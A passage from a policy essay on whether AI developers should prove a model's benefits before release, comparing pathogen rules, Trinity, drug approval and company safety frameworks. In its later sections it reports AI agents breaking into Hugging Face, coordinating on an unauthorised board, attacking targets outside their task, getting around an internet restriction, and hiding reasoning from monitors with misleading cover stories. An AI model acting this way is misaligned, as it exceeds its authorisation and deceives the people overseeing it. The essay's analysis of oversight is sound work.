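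Scientists still disagree about how large those benefits are. Adam, Magee and colleagues (2017), in *Does influenza pandemic preparedness and mitigation require gain‐of‐function research?*, argued that the expected benefits of the flu work had yet to appear while the risks remained. Shinomiya, Minari and colleagues (2022), in *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens*, thought nobody had adequately verified what such work had done for society. *Virology under the Microscope* (2023), a reply by a group of virologists to critics of their field, accepted that some experiments are too risky but said even research of this kind can "very clearly" advance vaccines and pandemic preparation. *Rational Discourse on Virology and Pandemics*, a response from the same year, objected that, of the experiments the virologists listed, none that created or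 enhanced a potential pandemic pathogen had led to an FDA-approved product.

The two sides are partly measuring different things. A laboratory result can improve surveillance without leading to a product, so a count of approved products will miss some benefits, though critics can at least check it. A failed search for benefits is also stronger evidence the later it takes place. New vaccines have often taken ten years or more to develop, so the lack of one in 2017 was weak evidence against the 2012 experiments.

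Farquhar and colleagues propose a way to avoid estimating benefits. An insurer or a public body would put a price on the risk, and the funder would add it to the cost of the grant. Suppose a project has one chance in 100,000 of starting a pandemic that kills 10 million people. That is 100 expected deaths, or $1 billion at the $10 million per life that American regulators use. If the chance is one in a billion, the price falls to $100,000. Scientists would still have to judge whether the knowledge was worth the price, but they could no longer treat the risk to the public as free. Estimates of tiny risks can differ this much, which weakens the scheme. No insurer could pay for the worst pandemics, so regulators would still have to deal with those.

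### The pathogen policy of 2026

The current American rules are stricter about the danger but vague about the benefit. On 20 July 2026, the White House issued the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which replaced the 2017 criteria and a 2024 policy. It bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". This is work that could have serious consequences for society and that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of any of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen spread more easily or resist treatment. In a summary with the same title, ASPR (2026), an office of the US health department, describes the banned research as having the highest risks "without commensurate benefits".

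Researchers who apply for federal money must state in writing whether their work might fall under the ban. If it might, and an agency is considering funding it, the lead researcher and a review panel at her institution must produce a full risk-benefit assessment and a plan for keeping the work outside the ban. A single national review body then makes a recommendation to the agency. The researcher therefore has the burden of proof, but she mainly has to show that the work is not too dangerous. According to a footnote, reviewers are supposed to weigh possible contributions to vaccines and treatments against the possible harm, but the policy provides no method or standard of evidence for doing so.

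An institution that breaks the policy's rules can lose federal funding for its life sciences research for up to five years. The policy has no penalty for a promised benefit that never arrives, and no procedure for checking whether it did. A virologist who promises better vaccines has to make the case only once, before the experiment, while a drug company that promises a cure has to show its results before it can sell it.

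CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that the ASM, formerly the American Society for Microbiology, objects that ending broad categories of research will make the country less able to respond to outbreaks. Even some scientists who want tighter rules fear that the wording is too vague to show what the government will fund, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). The National Institutes of Health announced in *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) that projects it had already flagged would stay paused until agencies had set up the review body, due by 18 October, and published guidance, due by 17 November. Researchers therefore have to wait while the government decides how to judge their evidence.

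### Trinity

The people who tested the first atomic bomb, at the Trinity site in New Mexico in July 1945, had to convince only themselves and their own government. Three years earlier, the physicist Edward Teller had raised the possibility that a nuclear explosion could set off a runaway reaction in the air's nitrogen. Calculations suggested that the reaction would die out because the hot gas would radiate energy faster than the reaction could supply it.

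The call for further work that Häggström quotes comes from a 1946 report, so nobody who approved the test a year earlier could have read it. But the gap that the physicists admitted, a complicated argument with too little experimental support, can hardly have been smaller at the time of the test. Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the project, reportedly told the writer Pearl Buck that he would have stopped if the chance of destroying the Earth had been above about three in a million. If so, he had a *risk acceptance criterion*, a stated limit on the risk a project may carry if it is to go ahead. With over two billion people alive, a risk at that limit meant about 7,000 expected deaths. Hans Bethe, who led the project's theoretical work, later insisted that ignition had been impossible, not just unlikely.

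Bethe was right, but physicists had good reason to distrust complicated calculations. In 1954, American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing. Fallout reached inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

Trinity also went ahead after its original benefit had disappeared. Many of the scientists had joined the project because they feared that Germany would build a bomb first. By the end of 1944 it was fairly clear that Germany would not, and one of the scientists, Joseph Rotblat, left. Germany surrendered two months before the test. By then the project's aim had become ending the war with Japan. No rule required anyone to reconsider the project when the first reason for it had gone.

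Häggström compares the Trinity test with OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in 2023. OpenAI's technical report concluded that the model probably couldn't yet copy itself and gather resources on its own, but added that fully understanding these risks needed further research. The comparison is useful because in both cases the people who admitted the gap in their knowledge belonged to the organisation that decided to go ahead. It is limited, though, because testers could experiment with GPT-4 before its release, whereas nobody could test whether the air would ignite without setting off a bomb.

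### Who should have the burden of proof?

A drug company must wait when the evidence is inconclusive, but the scientists at Trinity went ahead. The *precautionary principle* is meant as a general rule for such cases. In its mild form, which governments adopted in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage to the environment. This allows a government to act before it has proof of harm, but does not require it to. In its strong form, the principle forbids an activity that might cause serious harm until its proponents have shown that it is safe.

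The best-known legal argument for shifting the burden of proof comes from Christopher Weeramantry, a Sri Lankan judge at the International Court of Justice. In 1995 France was about to resume nuclear tests under a Pacific atoll, and New Zealand asked the Court to reopen an earlier case against French testing. The Court refused by twelve votes to three, because the earlier case had been about atmospheric tests. In his dissent, Weeramantry wrote that a country that fears irreversible damage often can't prove its case, because the evidence may be "in the hands of the party causing or threatening the damage". Here, France had studied the atoll and New Zealand had not. He thought the law couldn't protect the environment without a principle that dealt with this difficulty, and that the precautionary principle did so.

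This argument depends on who has the evidence, or can get it most easily, and not on the harm being likely or new technology being suspect. Putting the burden of proof on that party also gives it a reason to look for evidence, since a company that must prove its product safe will pay for studies it might otherwise avoid. An AI developer is in much the same position as France. The developer has the model, the test results and the records of how people use it, while the public has almost none of these. Häggström similarly says that developers should have to show convincingly, before release, that the risk of catastrophe is small.

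But Weeramantry's argument covers only evidence that somebody has or could obtain. No developer can show whether its model will lead to a cancer cure in 2040. If a developer has disclosed everything it knows and run every reasonable test, Weeramantry's reason for putting the burden of proof on it no longer applies. Hansson's reason still applies, because his rule depends on who imposes the risk rather than who holds the evidence.

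Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that the precautionary principle is a general principle of international law. Together with the human right to life, they argue, it obliges governments to reduce the risk that AI will cause human extinction. They accept that experts disagree about the probability, but they think a harm of this size is enough to create the duty. Governments would then have to decide what to demand of companies. Druzin and colleagues also acknowledge that lawyers still debate the principle's exact legal content, so a government that opposed regulation could dispute the obligation.

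*Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (Klotz, 2026) applies precaution to the supposed benefit instead. Horseshoe crabs have survived for over 450 million years without general intelligence, while humans have existed for about 300,000 years and can already destroy themselves. Klotz concludes that nobody has established that general intelligence helps a species survive in the long run, and that this uncertainty gives us a duty to be cautious about building it. A developer could accept this argument and still value a cancer cure, because people want more from intelligence than the long-term survival of their species. Klotz himself separates survival from other kinds of value.

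### Does precaution forbid every option?

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Laws of Fear* (2005), argues that the strong precautionary principle is incoherent. The principle forbids any step that might cause serious harm until somebody proves it safe. Since regulating a technology and leaving it alone can both cause serious harm, the principle forbids both. A country that bans nuclear power may burn more coal, and a regulator that demands more drug trials may leave patients untreated. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give clear advice only because people notice some risks and overlook others. They tend to fear new dangers more than familiar ones, and losses more than missed gains.

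Applied to AI, his objection means that a critic can't make the case against a release just by pointing to a possible disaster. Bostrom also appeals to a possible disaster when he argues that people are already dying and that AI might save them. If a developer must prove that its release is safe, by the same rule someone who wants a pause must prove that the pause won't cause any deaths, which is equally impossible.

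One reply is to apply the strong principle only to some harms. Sunstein himself accepts special precautions against catastrophes whose probability nobody knows, provided that governments also consider the precautions' downsides. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner argues in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006) that we should choose the option with the least bad worst outcome when we have no reliable probabilities, when some options could end unacceptably, and when we care relatively little about possible gains beyond what the safest option guarantees. He would consider only realistic outcomes, so nobody could block a technology by inventing a disaster.

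Gardiner's rule is coherent, but it doesn't settle the argument about AI, because people disagree about how much the gains matter. Someone young, healthy and fairly well off might think life is good enough that any further gain matters little compared with extinction, but a patient with a fatal disease would not say this about a cure. The rule works better when the delay would be short, since a cautious option that delays release by a few months guarantees nearly everything a quick release would offer.

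### What does slow approval cost?

There is good evidence, mostly from medicine, that delay can kill. The economist Sam Peltzman found in 1973 that the number of new kinds of drug reaching the American market each year had fallen by more than half since the 1962 law. He concluded that patients had lost more from missing useful drugs than they had gained from avoiding useless ones. Critics answered that the number had begun to fall before 1962 and had also fallen in other countries, so the law could explain only part of the decline.

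The best-known estimate of the lives lost by keeping drugs off the market came from the pharmacologist William Wardell. In the 1970s he calculated that one heart drug, practolol, could save 10,000 American lives a year if the FDA allowed it. Practolol turned out to damage some patients' eyes and cause dangerous scarring in the abdomen, and its maker withdrew it from general use. But other beta-blockers, the same type of drug, did prove to save lives after heart attacks, so the episode supports both the case for faster approval and the case for caution.

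A 1992 reform provides better evidence. Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees and use the money to hire more reviewers, and approvals became much faster. Tomas Philipson and three other economists estimated in 2008 that the earlier access had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, while drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons had taken no more than about 56,000. By these estimates, the FDA's earlier slowness had led to many early deaths, and speeding it up did far more good than harm.

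However, the companies still had to provide substantial evidence. The reform shortened the time applications spent waiting for a reviewer, so it shows the harm done by slow review rather than by the requirement for proof. The Covid-19 pandemic also showed the value of cutting other delays while still requiring proof. In March 2020, the FDA authorised the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine for some hospital patients under emergency rules that require only reason to believe that a product may work. It withdrew the authorisation in June, after a large trial found no benefit. The first vaccines went through trials with tens of thousands of volunteers and still reached the public within a year, because governments paid companies to manufacture them before the results were in.

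Early release can also prevent anyone from getting proof of benefit. Suppose a drug would save 10,000 lives a year if it works and kill 2,000 a year if it doesn't. Selling it one year before the trial ends would save lives on average if its chance of working is more than one in six. But few patients will risk receiving a placebo in a trial if they can buy the drug outside it. If early sales ruin the trial, and a harmful drug then stays on the market for ten years, the chance of working would have to be more than two in three. Deaths during a delay count as much as deaths from a bad drug, but the comparison also has to include what the trial would reveal.

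### How far do these standards fit general-purpose software?

The FDA approves a drug for a stated use. A developer that claims its software helps radiologists find tumours could meet the same standard, but no trial could test a model for everything that millions of people might do with it. Drugs have a milder version of this problem because American doctors may prescribe an approved drug for other purposes, but a doctor has to judge each case. A company may also change its model every few weeks, whereas a drug stays the same after its trial. And a drug trial mainly compares benefits and harms to the people who take the drug, so a similar trial of a model would miss harm to others, such as the victims of a scammer who uses it.

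The medical standard fits specific claims better than whole systems. Under it, regulators would require a trial for "this tool finds more tumours" and disregard "AI will cure disease", because nobody could write that on a label as a testable effect. But if they applied the standard to a general-purpose model as a whole, they would keep many useful tools from the public because no one could test every use.

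A developer that wants to release a model now and prove its value later is in effect asking for accelerated approval. It would need an indirect measure that is reasonably likely to predict the benefit. Scores on standard AI tests might serve, but a high score in biology may be no better at predicting cures than amyloid removal was at predicting better memory. As the aducanumab case shows, the developer would also need a deadline for confirming the benefit and a regulator willing to withdraw the model.

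Radiation rules suit a technology with many uses better, because governments judge types of practice. In medicine, the Commission separates three levels of justification: the use of radiation in general, a particular procedure for a particular purpose, and the treatment of one patient. A regulator could likewise accept AI in general but require a separate justification for uses such as agents that spend money without supervision. It couldn't copy the dose limit, because nobody has a unit for exposure to AI that works across settings, as the millisievert does in hospitals and power stations. Without such a unit, regulators would have to rely mainly on the justification rule, which a minister enthusiastic about AI could satisfy with a forecast of benefits.

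Pathogen research resembles frontier AI most closely, because its benefits are often knowledge that nobody can describe in advance and its dangers can spread to people who never agreed to them. The 2017 criterion most useful for AI is whether a safer method would work equally well. Reviewers can often judge this without knowing the size of the benefit. If a model might help find a cure, they can ask whether giving it to a few hundred medical laboratories would work as well as giving it to everyone. That comparison would not address Altman's claim that ordinary people benefit from having the tool themselves.

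The American pathogen rules also have a gap that would matter more for AI. They work mainly through federal grants, so a company that pays for its own research can largely ignore them. The 2026 policy does not prohibit purely computational research, even if someone uses it to design new pathogens, unless it involves a country, institution or person on a list of security concerns. However, the White House is to set up a group to monitor developments in AI and biology.

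Trinity is relevant only to releases that a company might be unable to reverse, such as a system that could escape human control or a dangerous model whose files anyone can download. For these releases, better evidence of benefit would not make up for a gap in the safety argument, and the people who find the gap should not be the only ones who decide whether to go ahead.

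## What do AI companies' rules and the law require before a release?

No American or European regulator requires developers to prove that a general-purpose AI model is beneficial before they release it, whereas the FDA requires such proof for drugs. Developers mostly follow safety frameworks they wrote themselves, and a few laws now require the largest developers to publish and follow theirs. A company that wants to count unproven benefits in favour of a risky release should explain how in its framework.

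### Where benefits enter the companies' rules

Anthropic gives benefits the most explicit role. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must explain whether, and if so why, Anthropic believes the risks it has identified are "justified by corresponding benefits". The policy covers catastrophic risks, such as threats to human existence. So Anthropic allows, in principle, benefits to make up for some risk of catastrophe, which Altman said he would refuse to do. But no developer can reduce such a risk to exactly zero, so anyone who releases a powerful model accepts a little of it, and Anthropic at least promises to make the comparison in public.

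But Anthropic sets no standard of evidence for the benefits. For each model, it must document test results, safeguards and how well the safeguards work, but it only has to give its reasons for believing that the benefits justify the risks. It could cite a trial showing that patients live longer, or a forecast that AI will one day cure cancer.

Outsiders may not get to examine those reasons before a release. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do next. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the directors. Outside review is required in only two cases. The first is when the Trust asks for it. The second is when the report covers a model that crosses Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research and the public version leaves out too much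 for readers to judge the conclusions. Reviewers must assess the risk information and the quality of the reasoning. They may dispute any key claim, but they are not required to check the benefits.

Anthropic also doesn't publish a Risk Report with every release. If it releases a much more capable model between reports, it must publish an analysis of that model's risks, but the policy doesn't require a new comparison of the risks with the benefits. The public might therefore not see the justification until months after the model comes out.

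Anthropic must also address benefits if it concludes that AI systems like its own pose a high risk but decides to go ahead partly because other companies would create most of that risk anyway. It must then describe "the benefits, if any" of continuing, including its ability to contribute to safety research and public policy, and the board and the Trust must both approve. These benefits are especially hard to verify because someone would have to compare the world with a hypothetical one in which Anthropic had stopped.

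According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped that unconditional pledge in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers stopped alone, the least careful would set the pace. It now promises to delay when it has a clear lead over its competitors or when all of them have shown that they can contain the risk. Otherwise, it would "strongly consider" a pause.

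xAI, the company that makes the Grok models, has moved in the opposite direction. In xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), the company thought it conceivable that, for some releases, the "expected benefits of model deployment may outweigh the risks identified by a particular benchmark". That wording no longer stands. xAI replaced the document on 30 June 2026, and in xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) it undertakes to proceed only if it judges the risks acceptable.

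The deleted passage contained a fairly good example, in which xAI might give a model that was dangerously good at hacking to a few trusted parties if that would help defenders more than attackers. The benefit and the harm both concern the number of successful attacks, so nobody has to weigh unlike things, such as a cancer cure against scams. Researchers could also look for evidence of the benefit by counting the flaws that defenders find and repair. xAI can still consider benefits without the passage, because whoever decides that a risk is "acceptable" can have them in mind without mentioning them, but the old text was more open about this.

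The other large developers focus on the danger that remains after they add safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists nine companies that set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger protection. OpenAI, one of the nine, opens its *Frontier Governance Framework* by acknowledging that its models "create significant benefits and also bring new risks", but its main rules for releases are in a separate Preparedness Framework. In the April 2025 version, a model that reached the High threshold needed safeguards that would "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* allows the general release of a model that has reached a threshold once a company body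 finds the safety case adequate. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough.

In *Our Approach to Frontier AI* (2025), Meta announced its rules as a way to "maximize the benefits" of its systems while guarding against the most serious risks. But version 1.1 of its *Frontier AI Framework* says Meta will stop developing a model that reaches the critical threshold if it cannot mitigate the risk. Taken literally, this means no promised benefit could justify continuing.

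| Framework | Condition for going ahead | May benefits offset risk? | Evidence of benefit required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Two senior officers approve the risk assessment | Yes | No standard; the company explains its reasoning |
| xAI, December 2025 (replaced) | Test scores within set limits, balanced with other factors | Yes, in some cases | No standard |
| xAI, June 2026 | xAI judges the risks acceptable | No stated rule | None |
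| OpenAI, April 2025 | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | No stated rule | None |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | A company body finds the safety case adequate | No stated rule | None |
| Meta, version 1.1 | Meta can mitigate any critical risk | Not at the critical level | None |

For a coding assistant, a developer could reasonably reply that these are safety documents, and that customers already test whether the product is useful by deciding whether to pay for it. But a customer's payment shows only that a product is worth the price to her, not that it will lead to cures or that it is worth the risk to people who never bought it.

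### How much risk is acceptable?

If companies won't measure benefits, they need a clear criterion for acceptable risk, such as Compton's reported limit of three chances in a million for the first atomic test.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes how a complete criterion would work. The company first states the most risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity. For example, it might accept at most one chance in 10,000 a year that a release contributes to an attack that kills more than 1,000 people. It then picks something it can measure, such as how well a model helps novices to grow a virus, and works out how strong the safeguards must be at each level of ability to keep the risk below the limit. If it can't make the safeguards strong enough, it pauses. When the limit is explicit, outsiders can also see if the company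 later relaxes it.

Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent. The median was 18 per cent and the lowest score was 8 per cent. No company reached 25 per cent for defining how much risk it would tolerate, and most used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them. Companies could have scored higher by adopting practices their peers already used. One that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent.

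These percentages measure what companies have promised, and a careful company may do more than it promises. SaferAI, the organisation behind the review, took its criteria largely from a risk management framework that one of the reviewers had helped to write, so a different organisation might have given different marks. But the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reached a similar conclusion after several companies had revised their rules. It found that the frameworks still "have weak teeth" and that some lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

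xAI's framework of December 2025 shows that numbers alone are not enough. One criterion for release was that a model must answer fewer than one in 20 of a set of forbidden questions about biology and chemistry. If each question had a separate one-in-20 chance of getting through, somebody who asked 50 of them would have about a 92 per cent chance of at least one answer. Another was that a model must be dishonest less than half the time on a test that puts it under pressure to lie, so a model that lied in 49 per cent of cases would pass. Neither figure tells us how likely the model is to cause a disaster. Still, anyone could see that these limits were weak and say so. In the June 2026 text, xAI dropped both numbers along with the sentence about benefits, and critics now have less to test.

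Risk managers use the word "risk" in two ways. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two international standards. ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, including good effects, so releasing a model too late can also be a risk for a company. ISO/IEC Guide 51 defines risk by the probability and severity of harm. Ziosi and colleagues think this definition suits frontier AI better because the aim is to protect people. They also warn that the industry's new safety practices may undermine established risk management.

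ISO 14971, the standard for medical devices, sensibly puts reducing risk before weighing benefits. A manufacturer first reduces each risk as far as practicable. If a remaining risk is still too high, the manufacturer may gather data to show that the medical benefit outweighs it. It must also judge all the device's remaining risks together. An AI company could adopt the same order, under which a forecast without data would not be enough to justify a risk that is still too high.

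Few of the AI frameworks deal properly with that last step. xAI now promises to judge "each identified systemic risk and the overall systemic risk", but gives no rule for getting from one to the other. It currently considers four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and large-scale manipulation. If each has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe this year, each may look acceptable alone, but the total could be as high as 0.4 per cent. If five companies each run the same risks, the total could be almost 2 per cent. The total would be lower if the dangers tended to occur together, but it could never exceed the sum of the individual risks. People exposed to these risks care about the total, and no single company's framework limits it.

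"Catastrophic" also means different things in different documents. A cyberattack on a power grid that killed 200 people and cost half a billion dollars could count as a catastrophe under California law, but it would fall well short of OpenAI's definition of severe harm and probably of Anthropic's idea of a catastrophe. Altman says he would accept some bad things but not catastrophe, and how much harm that allows depends heavily on which definition he has in mind.

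### What the law adds

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a weapon of mass destruction, a crime or cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes its developer's or user's control.

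This excludes most of the harms that Altman said society should accept. If criminals use a chatbot to cheat a million people out of $2,000 each, the losses total $2 billion, but they come from a million separate incidents, each directed by people. California has ordinary laws against fraud, but SB 53 doesn't require a developer to estimate these losses, let alone show that its model's benefits are worth them.

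For the harms it does cover, the law requires a large developer to publish a framework and follow it. The statute, in the copy on the legal website Counsel Stack, defines a framework as protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". The definition doesn't mention benefits. Stelling and colleagues report that a company can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, though nobody yet knows exactly what would count as a violation. The risk of a fine gives a company a reason to avoid specific commitments that are easy to break, such as "we will answer fewer than one in 20 forbidden questions", and write vague ones that are almost impossible to break, such as "we will take appropriate measures".

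Another California law, AB 2013, also took effect in January 2026 and comes a little closer to addressing benefits. It requires developers to describe their training data and explain how the data serve the system's intended purpose, but not to show that the system achieves that purpose. xAI answered that it aims to build truth-seeking models that "accelerate human scientific discovery", and that its data are intended to further this aim.

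The European Union's AI Act gives a regulator more power. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate "systemic risks", and they can show compliance by following a code of practice. The code lets each company define acceptable risk, but the company must justify its definition to the EU's AI Office. METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a model document for a hypothetical developer, states the resulting rule that development, release or use "proceeds only when corresponding risk is deemed acceptable". A later draft, METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025), draws mainly on the code's safety chapter. xAI's new wording follows the code almost exactly, which probably explains why xAI dropped the sentence about expected benefits.

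Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also ask them to restrict or withdraw a model. The Commission would use these powers mostly after a release, and the law doesn't require a developer to prove any benefit beforehand.

Elsewhere, the AI Act requires the Commission to consider the "magnitude and likelihood of benefit" to individuals and society before it adds a new use of AI to its list of high-risk uses. This resembles the way governments justify types of practice with radiation, because an official, rather than the company that would profit, weighs how large and how likely the benefit is. But the result decides only how strictly the law will regulate the use. Developers don't have to establish a benefit before releasing a general-purpose model.

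New York nearly adopted a test that would have allowed courts to consider benefits. The version of the RAISE Act that the legislature first passed, in June 2025, would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". In American negligence law, whether a risk is unreasonable depends partly on how useful the risky activity is. A developer might therefore have had to persuade a judge that its claimed benefits were real. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on the understanding that lawmakers would rewrite it to resemble California's law. The final version, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, instead requires large developers to publish frameworks and report incidents promptly.

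The White House has asked for less. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord. According to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, each company would have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. No court can enforce these promises. Even a strict auditor could check only whether a company had followed its own rules, and none of those rules specifies how much evidence a benefit needs.

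So neither these laws nor the accord requires a developer to prove that a general-purpose model is beneficial before releasing it. A developer would usually have to do so only if it sold the model for a regulated purpose, such as diagnosing disease.

### GPT-6 Astra: a restricted release

Two decisions that OpenAI made in September 2026 show how these rules work in practice. Both followed an incident in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR, which investigates dangerous abilities in AI, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board, and about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to work out how the test was scored, although news reports often describe them as trying to cheat.

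On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cyber risk. The April 2025 framework defined that level roughly as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI began releasing the model on 3 September. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers can use the model's full abilities.

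OpenAI in effect claimed that it could separate the model's useful abilities from its most dangerous ones. Restricting access passes the safer-method test from pathogen research for the cyber benefit, because a few hundred security teams can fix many flaws without the whole public having the tool. But OpenAI released the same underlying model to ordinary users for everything else Astra does, and their safety depended on the company's filters.

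Britain's AI Security Institute tested a version of Astra before release, with the cyber filters switched off. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, the model carried out an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2 per cent of simulated runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The danger to the public depends heavily on how many such attacks the filters would stop, which a test without them could not measure. If they stopped 99 per cent, about 3 runs in 1,000 would still end in an attack; if they stopped half, about 146 would.

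The institute's finding became public on 28 September, more than three weeks after the release began, so government testers could check part of OpenAI's claim in time but users and bystanders could not. Some outsiders had access to the model, so the release was not fully opaque. But the testers in Rodriguez's account could not vouch for Astra, and OpenAI's framework did not require the company to wait until they could.

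### GPT-6.1 Astra: a release called off

Later that month, however, OpenAI abandoned the planned October release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. About a week earlier, an agent in training had got around a restriction on internet access and asked an outside chatbot questions, and OpenAI had paused other work with its most capable models.

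Most of the scientists quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* welcomed the decision. Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems, compared it to a carmaker holding back a car whose brakes sometimes fail, but added that the published information doesn't show how likely the model was to cause harm. Fazl Barez, who leads an AI governance group at Oxford, said OpenAI had not explained publicly what staying within scope and authorisation meant. He also warned that training a model to do better on the tests it failed may not fix the underlying fault.

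OpenAI claimed that the model was not safe enough but showed the public almost nothing, so nobody outside the company could check. An unexplained claim of danger is easier to believe than an unexplained claim of safety, because a company that withholds a product gives up revenue. But a company could also cite safety to hide that a product wasn't ready. If GPT-6.1 would have helped medical researchers, they lost that help without being able to see why.

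The two decisions are also hard to reconcile. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with filters, though the model went beyond its task in more than a quarter of the British runs. It shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which went beyond its limits in OpenAI's own tests. The new model may have been much worse or had faults that filters can't catch, or OpenAI may have become more cautious after the incident in training. Any of these would be a good reason to treat the two models differently. But without a published limit and results, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether it applied the same standard twice or changed it within a month.

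### Models that never come out

By November, some Anthropic and OpenAI employees doubted that the companies should release their newest models at all. More than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that the best unreleased models were far more powerful than anything on sale and hard, or even impossible, to control in internal tests. Some models hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought these problems could be solved, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several feared that executives would put profit before safety.

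Her sources are unnamed, so readers can't judge how representative they are, and worried people may be more willing to talk to a journalist. But the companies' replies did not dismiss the concern. An OpenAI spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "the hardest safety work is still ahead" and that the company might hold back even to its own disadvantage.

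One proposal is to keep the most powerful models inside the companies and release only the models' output, or narrower products for fields such as science. For example, Mills reports that a mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased model to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old. Other mathematicians can check the proof without using the model. A benefit that can reach the public this way does little to justify releasing the model itself.

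Some benefits of AI have already arrived, and a number of them came from models that nobody outside the companies can use. This complicates a contrast in The New Voice of Ukraine's *AI safety concerns spark researcher-management rift over model risks* (2026), which describes the promised benefits as forecasts and the risks as already emerging. The contrast is broadly fair for cures and reduced inequality.

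As Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Unreleased models carried out the attack on Hugging Face, which had no say in whether OpenAI ran the test. Keeping models internal also has a political drawback, because if only a few companies can use the best models, they gain the kind of power that Altman has said no single laboratory should have.

Many legal duties begin when a company releases a model, so a company that stopped releasing its best models might have to explain itself less often while taking larger risks. Under California law, a company deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, so a model used only by the company's own staff has not been deployed. However, California does require frameworks to cover internal use, and the European code applies to development as well as release.

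American politicians reacted quickly to the report. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* quotes Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat from Texas, saying that Americans "deserve to hear directly from these employees". Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii called putting off action until the following year "absolutely indefensible".

Employees may be best placed to check a company's claims about an unreleased model. Under its policy, Anthropic shows the full version of each Risk Report to at least 200 employees, lets staff report violations anonymously and promises not to use contracts to stop them from raising safety concerns in public. Employees could report a violation if they found that the company had skipped a promised safety measure. They could also object that the promised benefits were too speculative to justify the risk, but they could not report this as a violation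 because the policy sets no standard of evidence for benefits.

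## Have promised AI benefits been measured, and can they be tested before full release?

Companies don't set themselves a standard of evidence for benefits, but some of their promises are specific enough to check. In November 2026, as Anthropic prepared to go public, Dario Amodei told investors in a video that cancer, Alzheimer's disease, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past", and that he thought this would take less than a decade. It will be clear by the end of 2036 whether he was right, but a company that wants to count such cures in favour of a release today needs evidence much sooner.

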